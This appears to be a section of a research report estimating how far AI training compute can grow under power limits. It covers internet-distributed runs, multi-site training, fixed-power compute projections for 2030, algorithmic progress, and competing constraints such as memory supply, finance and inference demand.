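### The largest runs over the internet

The largest models trained this way come from small companies and volunteers who pool chips over the internet. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, as the largest such run completed. More than 70 participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is close to the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. The network was already planning a trillion-parameter run.

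"Largest" here refers to finished models. The company 0G, which develops the competing system DiLoCoX, points out that it tested the system with 107 billion parameters in 2025, but this test of the framework did not produce a comparable finished model.

Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens), roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that earlier internet runs used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Covenant-72B may not be the largest by compute. According to *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants each ran eight B200 GPUs. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44 for newer racks, 160 of these chips would draw about 0.4 MW, which any grid could supply.

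The main obstacle to larger training runs over the internet is collecting enough chips. Communication did not keep this run small, since Templar, the project behind it, reported that communication added only 6% at an early stage. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but doubts that they will catch up with the frontier this decade. Large developers own their chips and can afford dedicated fibre, so slow connections and a shortage of chips don't limit them in the same way.

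### What large developers have built

Google has trained large models at more than one site for years. Epoch AI reports that Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, was probably trained in several data centres, and that Gemini 2.5 used several neighbouring buildings. Google has not disclosed how far apart the sites were. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. It expected fibre to join them into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

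Microsoft plans to go much further by training across "multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" over a dedicated network, as quoted by Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 1,000 km apart. Once complete, they would together draw 3.5–4.1 GW including cooling, about enough for the 4 GW run at the low end of EPRI's forecast for 2030. The network shows that Microsoft intends to train across sites, but not that a frontier run has used both.

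Meta has kept its largest cluster, Prometheus, in one place. Lee and colleagues report that its many buildings work as a single machine. This avoids the limits of a single building, but all the power still has to reach one area.

Equipment makers expect more long-distance links. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks that join clusters in different regions.

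### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and sites can do this without exchanging gradients. They only need to receive updated parameters and send back text.

The text takes little bandwidth. At 32 bits per token, a billion tokens come to 32 gigabits. A copy of a 4-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter is 32 terabits, a thousand times as much, but it does not have to arrive immediately. Epoch AI notes that sites can often generate attempts with a version of the model that is two to five steps old, so the chips can keep working while the new parameters arrive.

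Prime Intellect, a distributed-training company, used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted it. If a 4 GW run had the same split and both kinds of work used the same power per unit of compute, only 0.8 GW would need to be at closely linked sites. The other 3.2 GW could be on any grid with spare power. A generating site could also switch off for a few hours without stopping the run, which makes it a good flexible load.

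The right split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in a frontier run is unknown, and pretraining still takes some of it. But as reinforcement learning takes a larger share, the network between sites becomes less of an obstacle to spreading the run over several grids.

### Why companies still build single campuses

A single campus is simpler to run than several distant sites. Long-distance links add points of failure, and engineers have to coordinate saved copies of the model, schedules and software between sites. A single campus also gives a developer a wider choice of training methods, because any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, while a future method that needs much more communication might work only on one campus.

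Building many sites also means dealing with many authorities. Epoch AI considers getting permits for fibre across state lines a bigger problem than the cost of the fibre, and each site needs its own land, workers and grid connection. If each of 23 sites had a 90% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance of all being ready on time would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. But the developer could start with the sites that were ready, which would provide about 90% of the planned capacity on average. A single campus avoids coordinating so many projects, but one refused permit or late power line can delay the whole campus.

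Splitting a run doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI says that requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months, and every site in its design exceeds 200 MW. Dividing 10 GW into sites below that size would require more than 50 of them. Utilities still take less financial risk on each smaller load and need fewer new lines. The largest US transmission corridors carry 6–7 GW over long distances, so 10 GW in one place would need more than one.

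The largest single sites have kept pace with the trend so far, so developers have not needed to spread a run across several. Some plan far larger campuses. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to link sites only when they have no better option, probably for runs above 10 GW. Linking could start with smaller runs, since none of the planned sites Epoch AI lists would reach 4 GW.

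### Which limits remain

If a training run is spread over several grids, its power doesn't all have to come from one place. Five sites of 800 MW each could share a 4 GW run, and each would add less than 1% to peak demand in a region the size of PJM or Texas. The run could also draw on the spare off-peak capacity that Norris and colleagues found across 22 regions, most of which a single site could not use.

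A 4 GW training run spread over five sites needs as much dependable generating capacity and as many chips as it would at one, so the hardware would still cost roughly $88 billion. One developer can look for unused capacity on several grids, but if its competitors do the same, they will soon use up the best locations. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 2–45 GW for one developer already assumed that it could combine sites across the country, so distribution does not add to that range.

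## How much would training compute still grow if power ran short?

If the power available for the largest training run stopped growing, training compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.5–1.8 a year, because chips keep improving and runs can last somewhat longer. In the past, it grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms would make up part of the difference, but they also depend on compute.

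### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

When a machine becomes more efficient, each use costs less, so people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the extreme case, the Jevons paradox, use grows so much that total energy consumption rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

AI has followed this pattern so far. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have grown 15-fold (10 × 1.5), but major providers reported only three times as many active users. Heavier use probably explains much of the rest, since reasoning, video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as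 simple text.

Developers have also used efficiency gains for larger training runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable American models. EPRI reports that after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment. DeepSeek's efficiency did not prevent these increases, but the timing is weak evidence that it caused them, because the companies may have planned them anyway.

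How better chips affect power demand depends on what limits the developer. A developer limited by money buys as much computing power as its budget allows. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 (36–66%), while computation per watt grows about 40% a year. On a fixed budget, the developer's power demand would grow only about 6% a year (1.49 / 1.40 ≈ 1.06). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) likewise reports that the watts bought with each dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, so this developer's power demand rises with its spending.

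A developer limited by power would use every gain in FLOP per watt to do more computation, so its demand for power would not fall.

### Compute at fixed power

The formula for power draw can be rearranged to give the compute:

**training compute = (power draw × duration × utilisation × peak FLOP per watt) / overhead factor**

If power, utilisation and the overhead factor stay the same, compute grows only through efficiency and duration. EPRI's assumed growth rates, 33–52% a year for efficiency and 10–20% for duration, give:

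- 1.33 × 1.10 = 1.46 times a year
- 1.52 × 1.20 = 1.82 times a year

At those rates, training compute would take between 2.4 years (ln 4.2 / ln 1.82) and 3.8 years (ln 4.2 / ln 1.46) to grow 4.2-fold, which took one year on the old trend.

Even this pace would be hard to keep up for long. The 52% includes a one-time gain from lower precision, and runs gain little from lasting more than about 200 days. If durations stopped growing and efficiency improved 26–40% a year, training compute would take 4.3–6.2 years to grow as much as the trend has it growing in one.

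With fixed power, the developer would also have to keep replacing old chips to benefit from more efficient ones. Suppose it replaces a quarter of its hardware every year, and each year's chips are 40% more efficient than the last. The site would then have about 65% of the computing power it would have with only the newest chips. Its computing power would still grow 40% a year, but from a lower level.

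### The largest run in 2030

The table below shows the largest run possible at three levels of power, assuming that:

- the run lasts 200 days (1.73 × 10⁷ seconds) and has the full power throughout
- the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation
- the overhead factor is 2
- the chips do 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, twice as much as Nvidia's Rubin, which is what three years of 26% growth would give.

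For 1 GW, the calculation is:

**(10⁹ × 1.73 × 10⁷ × 0.35 × 1.8 × 10¹³) / 2 = 5.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

| Power | Compute with Rubin chips (FLOP) | Compute with chips twice as efficient (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Delay behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 110 | 18 months |
| 5 GW | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 540 | 5 months |
| 10 GW | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 1,100 | none |

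The last two columns are for the more efficient chips. The delay is measured against the 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the trend gives for early 2030.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 1–5 GW would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The results for 1 and 5 GW fall towards the top of that range. Epoch AI allowed for runs as short as two months, which explains much of its lower figure. It also expected chips in 2030 to be four times as efficient as the H100, and Rubin is already about three times as efficient at 8 bits.

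A 1 GW limit is pessimistic, since Colossus 2 can already draw about 1.7 GW, including cooling. With 5 GW, a developer would be only a few months behind the trend at the start of 2030, but the gap would then widen quickly. If power stayed at 5 GW until 2033, compute would grow 3–6 times over those three years, compared with 74 times if the trend continued.

### How much better algorithms could add

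Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better model designs, training methods or data. Researchers often combine it with physical compute in a measure called effective compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute that an older one did, a 10²⁸ FLOP run using the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, collects four studies that mostly cover pretraining. Their main estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year, with uncertainty intervals from 1.5 to 200. The article's best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance of being between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance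 from August, gives the published range as 3 to 60.

The 60× per year figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. That rate is probably too high for a developer at the frontier, which can't train on a stronger model's outputs as developers catching up can.

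Lower estimates agree more closely, but their agreement is weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply gains of about 3–4 times a year. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to measuring the progress that could continue under a power limit, because it examines how much capability rose at a fixed amount of training compute. Its results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

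The table combines three rates of algorithmic progress with the growth in physical compute. For the last column, we assume that capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute growth at fixed power | Effective compute growth on trend | Pace of capability growth, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.9–3.6 times | 8.4 times | 50–61% |
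| 3 times | 4.4–5.5 times | 13 times | 58–67% |
| 10 times | 15–18 times | 42 times | 72–78% |

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, capability would therefore advance at half to three-quarters of its usual pace while power stood still.

### Whether algorithms can improve without more compute

That is a big assumption, because some methods help more as runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from its experiments, the paper finds that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

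Based on those two measurements, the efficiency gain grows as compute to the power of 0.42. If compute grew 4.2 times a year, the gain would rise by 82% a year without any new invention. If compute grew only 1.46–1.82 times a year, the gain would rise by 17–28%. This is a rough illustration because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, 500 million times less than Grok 4 used. Epoch AI points out that models have kept improving recently without much growth in training compute, which suggests better data matters too.

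Finding new methods takes compute as well. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale, so researchers have to test them in large runs. Producing better data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that having one model write the training data for a larger one could take about as much compute as training the larger one, though it called this very speculative.

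Nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute for experiments stopped growing. AI systems that do research might find better methods with the same chips, but testing those methods would still take compute. For a shortage lasting several years, the first two rows of the table seem a safer guide than the third.

### Would power run short first?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

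| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that power would probably run short first, followed by chips, but that power supply might be easier to expand because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 GW before.

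In 2026, memory looks like the tighter limit. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and connecting it to the processor requires advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the supply of the most advanced processor dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

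Dies have since become scarce too. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, reported in March that TSMC was making too few 3-nanometre wafers to meet demand, and that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. If power were the main limit for the whole industry, unused chips would be piling up and memory makers would have stock to sell. Some sites, such as Meta's Hyperion, are waiting for power, but their owners can send the chips elsewhere.

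This order could reverse before 2030. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Since efficiency improves about 1.4 times a year, the power those chips need grows by a factor of 2.5 / 1.4 = 1.8. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Four more years of growth at that rate gives:

**30 GW × 1.8⁴ = about 300 GW**

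The IEA expects all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, to draw an average of 108 GW in 2030. Either power supply will grow far faster than the IEA expects, or chip sales will have to slow. If memory makers catch up with demand around 2028, power could well become the main limit after that.

A shortage of money could stop the growth before a shortage of power does. The IEA notes that technology companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds alone, so construction now depends on investors' confidence. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI infrastructure is approaching 1% of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49 times a year, as it does now, quadrupling the industry's computing power every year would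 require spending to grow 4 / 1.49 = 2.7 times a year. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 would exceed $7 trillion in 2029.

A single large run is much easier to finance. At $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt, a 5 GW cluster would cost $110 billion, or $22 billion a year over five years. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. For one leading developer, getting enough power and chips is probably harder than raising the money.

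### What training competes with

A developer has to divide its power among the final training run, experiments and inference. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D.

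If final training runs still took less than a quarter of the research and development half, as in 2024, they would get at most:

**1.9 GW × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.24 GW, averaged over a year**

OpenAI could run one model at nearly 0.9 GW by concentrating a year's allowance into 100 days, but only if its experiments and other models used less power during that time. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts in total. If that means 12 GW, the same shares would allow an average of 1.5 GW over the year, or 2.7 GW if concentrated into a 200-day run. A 5 GW run of that length would need nearly twice the usual share.

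A power shortage would probably push that share down. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that 80% of compute could go to training relied on training compute growing fourfold a year. It assumed that inference would need as much compute as the previous year's training. If training compute grows by a factor of g, training's share is:

**g / (g + 1)**

The formula puts training's share at 80% when g is 4, but only 59–65% when g is 1.46–1.82. It is very simple, and real shares also depend on how many people use the models. But EPRI also expects training's share to fall relative to inference if training runs grow more slowly.

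If power is scarce in one place, a developer can move inference to another grid and leave the best site for training, because inference does not need one large cluster. That would not help if power were short everywhere.

Inference also brings in the revenue that pays for everything else. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Chiam and colleagues believe revenue would have grown faster with more compute. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for its share of the two Colossus sites. A developer with a gigawatt site may therefore earn more by renting it out than by using it to train a larger model.
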